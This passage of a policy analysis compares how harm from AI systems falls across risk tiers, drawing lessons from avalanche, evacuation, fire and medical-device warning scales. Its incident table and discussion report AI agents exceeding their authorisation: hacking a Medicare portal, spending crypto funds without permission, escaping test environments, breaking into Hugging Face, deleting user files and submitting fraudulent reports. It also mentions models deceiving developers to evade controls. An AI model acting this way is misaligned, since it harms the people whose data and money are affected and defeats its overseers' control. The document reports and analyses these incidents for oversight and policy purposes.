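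Even a complete count would treat a minor scam and a fatal crash as one incident each. The avalanche figures at least count deaths.

### Incidents at AI developers

OpenAI has published reports on 19 incidents in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) did things nobody had authorised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the earliest was in January 2026 and the latest on 6 October, with most in May or June. OpenAI marked two of the four newest reports "critical", but that label describes the incident and doesn't mean the model was in the Critical tier.

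The table combines some of these with other incidents from 2025 and 2026. It contains only cases that somebody discovered and made public, and OpenAI has disclosed unusually many, so it isn't a representative sample.

| Incident | Date | System | Tier at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers backed by a state used AI for espionage | by April 2026 | not named | unknown |
| People made sexual deepfakes of others without consent | by April 2026 | Grok | unknown |
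| Agents took over a German coding wiki | from May 2026 | OpenAI agents | unknown |
| An agent accessed non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | OpenAI agent | unknown |
| An agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website | June 2026 | internal OpenAI model | unknown |
| A model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol family | High, if the rating at release already applied |
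| Models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | High for Sol, unknown for the other |
| A model deleted users' files and databases | reported July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| Models escaped a test environment | disclosed by August 2026 | Anthropic models | unknown |
| An automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports | 6 October 2026 | OpenAI model | unknown |

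In every incident where the AI system's tier is known, the system was in High, OpenAI's middle tier. This is much weaker evidence for the middle-tier view than it looks, because OpenAI didn't rate any model Critical, its top tier, until September 2026. No officially rated model could have been in the top tier when most of these incidents occurred.

All three High entries also involve GPT-5.6 Sol or its close relatives. OpenAI rates Sol High for its abilities in cybersecurity and biology, which are more relevant to some of these incidents than to others. Breaking into Hugging Face required cybersecurity ability, but a much weaker model with access to the same computer could have deleted a user's files by mistake. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) attributes the deletions to the model's misreading of instructions and permissions.

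Unreleased models make the record harder to interpret. The second model in the Hugging Face incident was experimental, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), and had no published tier. Experts quoted in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026) thought the models involved might have passed thresholds that OpenAI had set for itself. If the experimental model was at the Critical level, part of the incident belongs in the top tier, which could change the result for the best-documented case in the table.

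### The Medicare breach

The Australian government revealed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked its Medicare Statistics Portal. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the hack happened in June, during a health research task. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

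Public accounts of an incident may contain little of the information needed to compare tiers. For this incident, the date, target and approximate harm are known, but the coverage doesn't name the model. OpenAI's report about hospital bed data describes a similar event in the same month but doesn't name the government website. The table lists the two separately, though they could be the same incident.

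Late discovery also makes incidents hard to count. All four of the incidents OpenAI added in October had happened in June, but it didn't learn of three of them until August or September, so a count made in July would have missed those three. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes further delays inside the Australian government.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all its evaluations. This is welcome, but it will make later models look worse than earlier ones because the company will catch more of what they do. More of those later models will be rated Critical. Recorded incidents in the top tier could therefore rise even if the true rate stayed the same.

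### Which incidents developers disclose

The German wiki incident became public only because others reported it. OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it was similar to ones it had already shared. It also argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such events (Fortune, 2026).

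Leaving out repeat incidents is reasonable for telling researchers about new kinds of failure, but it is a serious flaw when counting harm because the most frequent failures are the most likely to be missing. Ten similar incidents in the middle tier could be counted as one, the same as a single novel incident in the top tier.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 incidents, has a related problem because 21 of its 24 incidents from public sources come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which the company describes its models' abilities and tests. Thirteen of the 21 involve Mythos Preview, the most capable of the three models, seven involve Opus 4.7 and one involves Opus 4.6. These counts depend on how many examples Anthropic chose to describe for each model and how much its staff used each one, which limits the support they seem to give the top-tier view. *Documented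 AI Agent Incidents* also warns that worse incidents may have gone unreported.

### Harm that the tiers don't rate

Some of the most serious allegations against AI companies concern harm that no capability threshold covers. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted in suicides or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

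*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes a user whose long exchange with ChatGPT led him into a delusion. A chatbot doesn't need to be good at hacking or biology to do this kind of harm. Such harm seems to depend on how the model responds to a vulnerable person over many hours, which none of the categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measures.

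If somebody came to harm after talking to a model rated High, the case belongs under a separate heading, "not rated", because the model has that rating for what it can do in a laboratory or on a computer network. A simple tally would add the case to the middle tier. Had OpenAI released the same chatbot with weaker hacking skills, the tally would have put the harm in the bottom tier, although the conversation could have been identical.

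The EU levels do somewhat better because they cover how people use a system. But a general chatbot often has only transparency duties, so this kind of harm would mostly fall under limited risk, which may or may not count as a middle tier.

### Small harms that add up

Rules for reporting incidents can miss harm even when it is large in total. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applies them to ten real incidents. Five called for a full response and two for an alert. The criteria ruled out the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

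The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents such as the state-backed espionage, but less well for harms that are small individually. At the peak, people were using Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, or about 160,000 a day at that rate. Each image might score only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the 4 that triggers a full response.

Gomez and colleagues dealt with this by grouping incidents that share a root cause and then judging the severity of the group. The EU already requires financial firms to combine related computer failures in this way. Even after grouping, the deepfakes reached only level 3 in several categories at once when the researchers applied the scale's definitions strictly, and the scale has no rule for adding the categories together. Their decision to escalate therefore relied partly on judgement.

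Psychological harm is even harder to record as an incident because it has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many would have had these problems anyway, so measuring how many people ChatGPT harmed would require a comparison with similar people who don't use it. But if ChatGPT made matters worse for even 1% of them, that would be 5,000 people, and none of their individual conversations might look like a reportable incident.

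An incident meets one of the thresholds in California's SB 53 only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys property worth over $1 billion. The law has no provision for adding incidents together, so a thousand separate cases with one victim each would stay below that threshold. Official records built on such rules will make harm look more concentrated in rare disasters than it is.

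As a remedy, Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the normal rate of a continuing harm and raising an alarm when the rate changes abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud losses. This would catch a new model that made delusions more common. It wouldn't show which tier has the most harm, because a harm that stayed high but steady would never set off the alarm.

### A comparison with medical devices

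American medical devices offer a better test, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records how each device reached the market. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. When a device in the middle class needs review, it usually goes through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most devices in the highest class need premarket approval, which requires much stronger evidence.

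*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) covers 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Most of them, 80 (71%), were of devices cleared through 510(k), the middle tier of review. Another 21 (19%) were of devices with premarket approval, and 8 were of devices exempt from review.

The number of devices reverses the comparison. The US Government Accountability Office (2009), in *Medical Devices*, reported that the FDA cleared about 12,000 devices through 510(k) in the fiscal years 2003 to 2007 and gave about 170 original premarket approvals. Dividing the recalls by these numbers gives

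**510(k): 80 / 12,000 ≈ 0.7%**

**premarket approval: 21 / 170 ≈ 12%**

On this measure, a device in the strictest route was nearly 19 times as likely to have a serious recall. The true difference is probably smaller, because makers often need a new 510(k) clearance when they change a device, whereas changes to an approved device usually get a supplement to the existing approval. Counting the roughly 670 supplements as well would cut the ratio to about four. The periods also don't match, and many recalled devices had entered the market earlier.

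Even so, this is the avalanche pattern in a regulated technology. The middle class has the largest number of serious recalls because it contains far more devices, while the top class has more per device. The match isn't exact, since some devices in the highest class still went through 510(k) in those years. Recalls also don't measure harm, because a maker may withdraw a faulty device before it injures anyone or after it has been implanted in thousands of patients.

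The same comparison isn't yet possible for AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices. Nearly all AI devices are in the middle class, so nearly all recalls are bound to be there too. The top class has too few AI devices to show whether they are more dangerous.

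OpenAI's cyber tiers were in this position before September 2026. Now that several widely used models are rated Critical, a comparison like the one for older medical devices is possible in principle.

### What data would settle the question

To add up the recorded harm in each tier, researchers would need a reasonably complete set of incidents. For each one, they would need to know how severe the harm was and which tier the system was in for the relevant danger when the incident occurred. The tier has to be from that day because the model may have been re-rated or replaced by the time anyone investigates.

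The amount of use is needed to explain the result and to predict whether it will last. Suppose High models caused 60 incidents and Critical models 20, all equally severe. The middle tier would have three times as much harm. If High models had handled nine billion tasks and Critical models one billion, the rates would be

**High: 60 / 9 ≈ 6.7 incidents per billion tasks**

**Critical: 20 / 1 = 20 incidents per billion tasks**

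The middle tier's lead would then depend entirely on how much customers used each tier. If the total number of tasks and both rates stayed the same, the top tier would overtake the middle once Critical models handled more than a quarter of the tasks. OpenAI could calculate such rates from its own records, but outsiders can't.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses an export from MIT's tracker that covers 1,498 incidents, each with severity scores from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. The export also gives each incident's level under the EU AI Act, so a researcher could count how many incidents with severe physical harm fall into each level. This would be better than counting every incident equally, but it would still not account for developers' tiers or how much the systems were used.

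Adding up the scores would be a mistake. According to the AI Incident Database, a given score doesn't mean the same amount of harm in different categories, so a 4 for privacy can't be compared with a 4 for physical injury. A 4 also isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. It would be better to total deaths, injuries and financial losses separately.

The records must also be about equally complete in every tier. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats estimates from incident databases as lower bounds, which is sensible for a single trend, but lower bounds can't show which of two tiers had more harm. If records showed 100 injuries in the middle tier and 50 in the top tier, but covered 80% of middle-tier injuries and only 20% of top-tier injuries, the true numbers would be 125 and 250.

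Regulators are best placed to collect comparable records. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Allmendinger and colleagues point out that these reports aren't public. Authorities could publish totals for each tier without naming companies. They would also need reports on systems below the high-risk level; otherwise those tiers would look safe simply because nobody had to report on them.

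Even complete records would cover only harm that has already happened. None of the incidents in the table comes close to the scale of harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. Even if data on ordinary incidents showed that middle-tier systems have caused the most harm so far, a single catastrophe involving a top-tier system could make the top tier's total larger.

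## What each view would change in an AI framework

If harm is concentrated in the middle tiers, a framework should give detailed instructions for those tiers, because people keep using the systems in them. If harm is concentrated at the top, the framework should introduce the strictest safeguards early and protect the budget for them. If the pattern comes from how people count incidents, the most useful change is better records, and a tier's share of incidents is a poor reason to redraw its boundaries.

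Authorities that warn the public about avalanches, floods, fires and terrorism have already reworded, merged or abolished warning tiers, though the reasons for these changes are better documented than their results.

### New words for the same five levels

The European avalanche services are rewriting the descriptions in their danger scale, but forecasters will apply the five levels as they do now. EAWS's *Whether you're a beginner or an avalanche expert, your opinion counts* (2026) explains that the descriptions have hardly changed since 1993 and that plain language should replace technical terms.

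EAWS (2025) reports that in June 2025 delegates from 19 countries accepted a draft for consultation. The only part they rejected was black as the colour for level 5, which they replaced with dark red. The final vote was due at an online assembly in October 2026. EAWS doesn't seem to have published the result, but its working group plans to introduce the new scale for the winter of 2027/28.

The draft, *Proposal of the updated European Avalanche Danger Scale*, has separate advice for people in the mountains and for public authorities:

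| Level | People in the mountains | Public authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | watch for unstable snow where a slide would have serious consequences | stay informed; no safety measures needed |
| 2, moderate | assess snow and terrain carefully | stay informed; measures generally not needed |
| 3, considerable | choose routes cautiously and decide conservatively | be aware; measures occasionally needed |
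| 4, high | travel in avalanche terrain is not recommended | be prepared; evacuations and closures sometimes needed |
| 5, extreme | avoid all avalanche terrain | take action; evacuations and closures often needed |

The new text would still leave the choice of slope to tourers at level 3. It also keeps the word "considerable", which is risky because the same word cancelled the benefit of a better description in the Ipsos Reid test.

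The revision should be easier to evaluate than most, because if forecasters apply the levels as before, a change in deaths at level 3 can't come from a moved boundary. But Switzerland alone has about 12 avalanche deaths a year at level 3, which is too few to give a quick answer. If the new wording prevented a quarter of them, it would take about ten winters to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, even if the old death rate were known exactly. A group of countries with four times as many deaths in total could get an answer in two or three winters. Differences in snow from one winter to the next would make both times longer.

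### Japan merges two warnings

Until 2021, Japanese mayors could issue an evacuation recommendation and, if things got worse, an evacuation instruction. Residents were supposed to leave at the recommendation. After Typhoon Hagibis in 2019, a government working group surveyed residents and found that many thought the recommendation meant they should start preparing, or could leave if they wished. Only about a quarter identified it as the time to leave, according to the Cabinet Office's *Act for Partial Amendment of the Basic Act on Disaster Management*. Others waited for the instruction. Mayors complained that having two stages encouraged this, and several asked for a single stage.

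On 20 May 2021, Japan merged the evacuation recommendation and the evacuation instruction into a single instruction at alert level 4. According to the Cabinet Office, mayors now issue it when they would previously have issued the recommendation, so the stronger wording comes earlier.

This is the clearest case of a middle warning failing because there was a stronger one above it. Skiers at level 3 mostly know the rating and go out anyway, but many of these residents had misunderstood what the warning meant they should do. Removing the weaker warning is a good fix for that misunderstanding.

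Giving the order earlier also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a town reaches the old recommendation stage 20 times and the old instruction stage five times, and that two dangerous floods follow, both after an instruction. Two of the five instructions were right under the old rules, but only two of 20 would be under the new ones. In the laboratory experiments on alarms, people responded much less often when fewer alarms were right, so over the years people could become less likely to follow an earlier order.

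Heavy rain from July 2021 brought floods and a debris flow that killed many people, and Japan's government set up another study group. The Cabinet Office's *Study Group on Evacuation Concerning the Series of Heavy Rain Disasters* emphasises local leaders, drills and school lessons, because each resident still makes the final decision to leave. It gives no evacuation rates from before and after the merger. The deaths don't show that the merger failed, since nobody knows how many people would have stayed under the old system.

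Japan changed its weather warnings again at the end of May 2026. According to Weathernews (2026), the old system had become confusing as officials added warnings. For example, a storm surge "advisory" and a storm surge "warning" both belonged to alert level 4. The new system uses the same five levels for river flooding, heavy rain, landslides and storm surges. It also adds a category of warning for level 4, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Switch to Revamped Weather Warning System*.

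*Five-Level System Simplifies Disaster Information Sharing in Japan* (2026) lists the distinct action now assigned to each level. At level 2, families check their evacuation routes. At level 3, elderly people and others who need help leave, while everyone else gets ready. At level 4, everyone leaves. At level 5, a disaster is imminent or has already begun, and going outside may be more dangerous than staying in, so residents should not wait until then to leave.

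Two features of this system would suit AI. The middle level has different instructions for people who face different risks, and the decisive action comes one level below the top. Someone who thinks nearly all the harm from AI lies in the top tier should still want strict requirements in the middle tier, because waiting until the top tier to require safeguards may leave too little time to prepare them.

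### Fewer ratings, and ratings that never change

Australia reduced its fire danger ratings from six to four in September 2022: moderate, high, extreme and catastrophic. The authorities wanted a simpler scale with a plain instruction for each rating, from planning ahead at "moderate" to leaving risky areas at "catastrophic". Because the number of middle tiers fell from four to two, each will probably account for a larger share of the harm, even if fires and behaviour stay the same. Australia also replaced the index behind the ratings, so comparing deaths by rating before and after the change would mix the effects of new words, new boundaries and a new way of measuring danger.

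When OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025, it folded "medium" into the tier below High, whereas Japan's merger folded a weaker warning into a stronger one. The change made little difference to OpenAI, which had not used the old labels in its operations, but outsiders lost a public sign that a model was getting closer to High.

The United States abandoned its colour-coded terror alert in 2011, after nine years. The scale had five colours, but the national level never fell below yellow, the middle one. The colours also gave the public little idea of what to do. The Department of Homeland Security replaced them with two kinds of alert, elevated and imminent, that expire on a set date unless the department extends them.

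People have little reason to look at a rating that hardly ever changes, and AI ratings could have this problem. OpenAI rated all three of its GPT-5.6 models High in both cybersecurity and biology, so the label didn't help customers choose between them. An expiry date would at least force somebody to review the rating. Caputo and colleagues want regulators and companies to reassess released models when new attackers or jailbreaks appear, or when new tools make an old model more capable.

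### A required action for every AI tier

The middle-tier view most strongly supports a fixed action for each AI tier. A regulator could list the minimum safeguards for a High model instead of leaving OpenAI to judge which are sufficient. The list might include identity checks for users who want help with exploits, monitoring for misuse, and protection of the model's weights against theft.

Caputo and colleagues compare a mandate of this kind with what they call a "risk budget", which lets a company choose the cheapest safeguards that reduce the risk enough. They think the mandate may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to weigh cost against risk. They also suggest that some measures, such as protecting model weights, may be worth requiring whatever they cost.

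A mandate can be wasteful when a tier covers a wide range of models. Caputo and colleagues give the made-up example of a safeguard that costs $500,000 and makes it 10% harder to get dangerous help from a model. If it also cut expected harm by 10%, it would pay for itself only on a model with an expected harm above

**$500,000 / 0.1 = $5 million**

On a High model with an expected harm of $1 million, the same safeguard would cost five times as much as the $100,000 of harm it would prevent. This is the AI version of over-warning. Specialists who fit the safeguard to 20 High models also have less time for the one Critical model. Caputo and colleagues expect commercial pressure to cut corners to be especially severe for the most capable systems, so a company may not make up the time lost on the Critical model.

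Combining the two seems best. The regulator would require a short list of safeguards that nearly every model in the tier needs, and the company would have to justify its choice of the rest.

### Finer steps within a tier

If boundaries create much of the pattern, an AI framework would add sub-levels. *Subdivision of danger levels in the avalanche bulletin* (Heggli, 2022) explains that SLF began publishing sub-levels in November 2022 to make its bulletin more precise. The accident records show large differences in risk within a single level.

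At the 2025 assembly, representatives of the Austrian Alpine Club and a Bavarian safety commission asked for sub-levels in every country. EAWS records the objection that sub-levels have no agreed definition. If each country defined its own, the services could lose some of the consistency they have worked for. The services also still disagree about the five main levels, and the working group wants to settle those first.

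AI developers would have the same difficulty, with less data. Suppose the High tier is three standard errors wide on some test, and a developer divides it into three equal sub-levels. A model at the centre of the tier would be placed in the right tier 87% of the time but in the right sub-level only 38% of the time. If each sub-level carried a different duty, the developer would apply the wrong one more often than not. Sub-levels would still be useful as a rough signal, because the model would be placed in the right sub-level or the one next to it 87% of the time. A rating near the top of High could prompt the company to prepare Critical safeguards before it trains a successor. OpenAI's Sol line went from High to Critical in eight weeks, which leaves little time to build those safeguards from scratch.

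Naming the type of danger may help users more than adding a plus or minus sign to the level. In the blog post *Rethinking Avalanche Risk*, davidof (2026) estimates that the risk of a serious avalanche is six times as high at level 3 as at level 1, and up to twelve times as high when the bulletin also mentions a persistent weak layer. For an AI model, a rating of "High because it can write working exploits" would help a company that runs old software more than "High plus" would.

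### When use grows tenfold

Capability tiers don't account for how much a system is used, although expected harm grows with use. A rule could therefore require stronger safeguards when either capability or use passes a limit.

Suppose a High model handles one billion tasks a month and causes one harmful incident per 100 million tasks. Each incident costs its victims $200,000, so the harm comes to $2 million a month. The developer could add a team to investigate suspicious accounts, which would prevent three-quarters of the incidents. The team would cost $6 million a month however many tasks the model handled. At this level of use, it would prevent only $1.5 million of harm a month and wouldn't be worth the money.

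Then use grows to ten billion tasks a month, while the model itself doesn't change.

| Per month | Before | After, capability-only rule | After, capability and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Incidents | 10 | 100 | 25 |
| Harm | $2 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| Extra safeguards | none | none | $6 million |
| Harm plus safeguards | $2 million | $20 million | $11 million |

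Under the capability-only rule, the model is still High, so the developer has no new duty and harm rises tenfold. Under the other rule, the developer must hire the team, which saves $9 million a month overall. The limit on use should be the point at which the team starts to pay for itself:

**limit = monthly cost of the safeguard / (harm per task × share prevented)**

**$6 million / ($0.002 × 0.75) = 4 billion tasks a month**

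The argument works because the team has a fixed cost. A filter that costs the same amount per task is equally good value at one billion tasks and at ten billion, so a developer should either use it from the start or not at all.

The example also assumes that harm grows in proportion to use. If the extra nine billion tasks all came from office workers summarising documents, the number of incidents might stay at ten, and the developer would spend $6 million to prevent $1.5 million of harm. A better rule would count only the use relevant to the danger, such as security tasks by unvetted users. For a biological weapon, even that may be the wrong measure, because one capable group is enough, and it may have had access before use grew. The top-tier view therefore supports use limits for frequent harms like fraud and hacking but has little reason to rely on them for catastrophes.

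Companies could avoid a limit by splitting one model's traffic between several nearly identical versions, so the rule would have to count them together. It would also miss harm spread across the market, because ten companies with one billion tasks each would together do the same $20 million of harm without any of them reaching the limit. Nobody can count the tasks done with open weights, so the developer would have to assume heavy use before publishing the weights.

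European financial regulation already has a trigger of this kind. Gomez and colleagues report that, under the rules on computer failures at financial firms, the criteria for a major incident include effects on more than 10% of users or more than 100,000 clients. The roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users in OpenAI's mental health estimate would be about five times the 100,000 threshold but, at 0.07% of users, far below the 10% threshold. A percentage stays the same when a model's users and victims both grow tenfold, so a rule meant to respond to growth needs an absolute number.

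### What the reporting rules ask for

Incident rules in Europe and the United States mostly depend on how much harm has occurred. The EU AI Act defines four kinds of serious incident, and Gomez and colleagues note that all of them require actual harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. The EU's Code of Practice turns the Act's duties into reporting steps for general-purpose models.

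California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, although the developer may never find out what the thieves did with the model. Gomez and colleagues found one kind of incident that counts without confirmed harm, which is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. They also show that moderate harm can fall outside the law, giving the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but stays below the limits on casualties and damage.

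New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. SB 315 will also require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of the four appears to require developers to state a model's tier when they report an incident. If the report names a released model, an official can usually find its tier in the system card. An unreleased model, such as the experimental one in the Hugging Face incident, may have no published tier.

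The top-tier view calls instead for reporting some events before anyone is hurt. Gomez and colleagues propose immediate escalation if a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if somebody steals its weights, or if its developer loses control of it. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Early reporting makes sense when there is little time to act, the damage could be severe and permanent, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the harm. It will produce some false alarms, but these should be tolerable as long as the list of events stays short.

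### Putting the tier in the incident report

Adding the tier to the incident report is the easiest of these changes, and the counting view supports it most strongly. The form would need to record the model's rating for the relevant danger on the day of the incident, or "not rated" if the framework doesn't cover that kind of harm. It should also show whether the developer gave the rating as a precaution, because such ratings add to the middle tier's total.

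Tiers from different companies would still not be directly comparable, since High at OpenAI and the band between two of Anthropic's thresholds cover different abilities. Regulators could publish separate totals for each company's scheme, or ask for the test results behind the ratings. They would also need usage figures, which companies regard as commercially sensitive. Broad ranges, such as one to ten billion tasks a month, would reveal less and often be enough to show whether an incident rate had changed tenfold.

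A company might respond by rating its models lower to keep incidents out of its higher tiers. Illinois's audits could provide a check on this if auditors compared the tier in each report with the test results the company had at the time.
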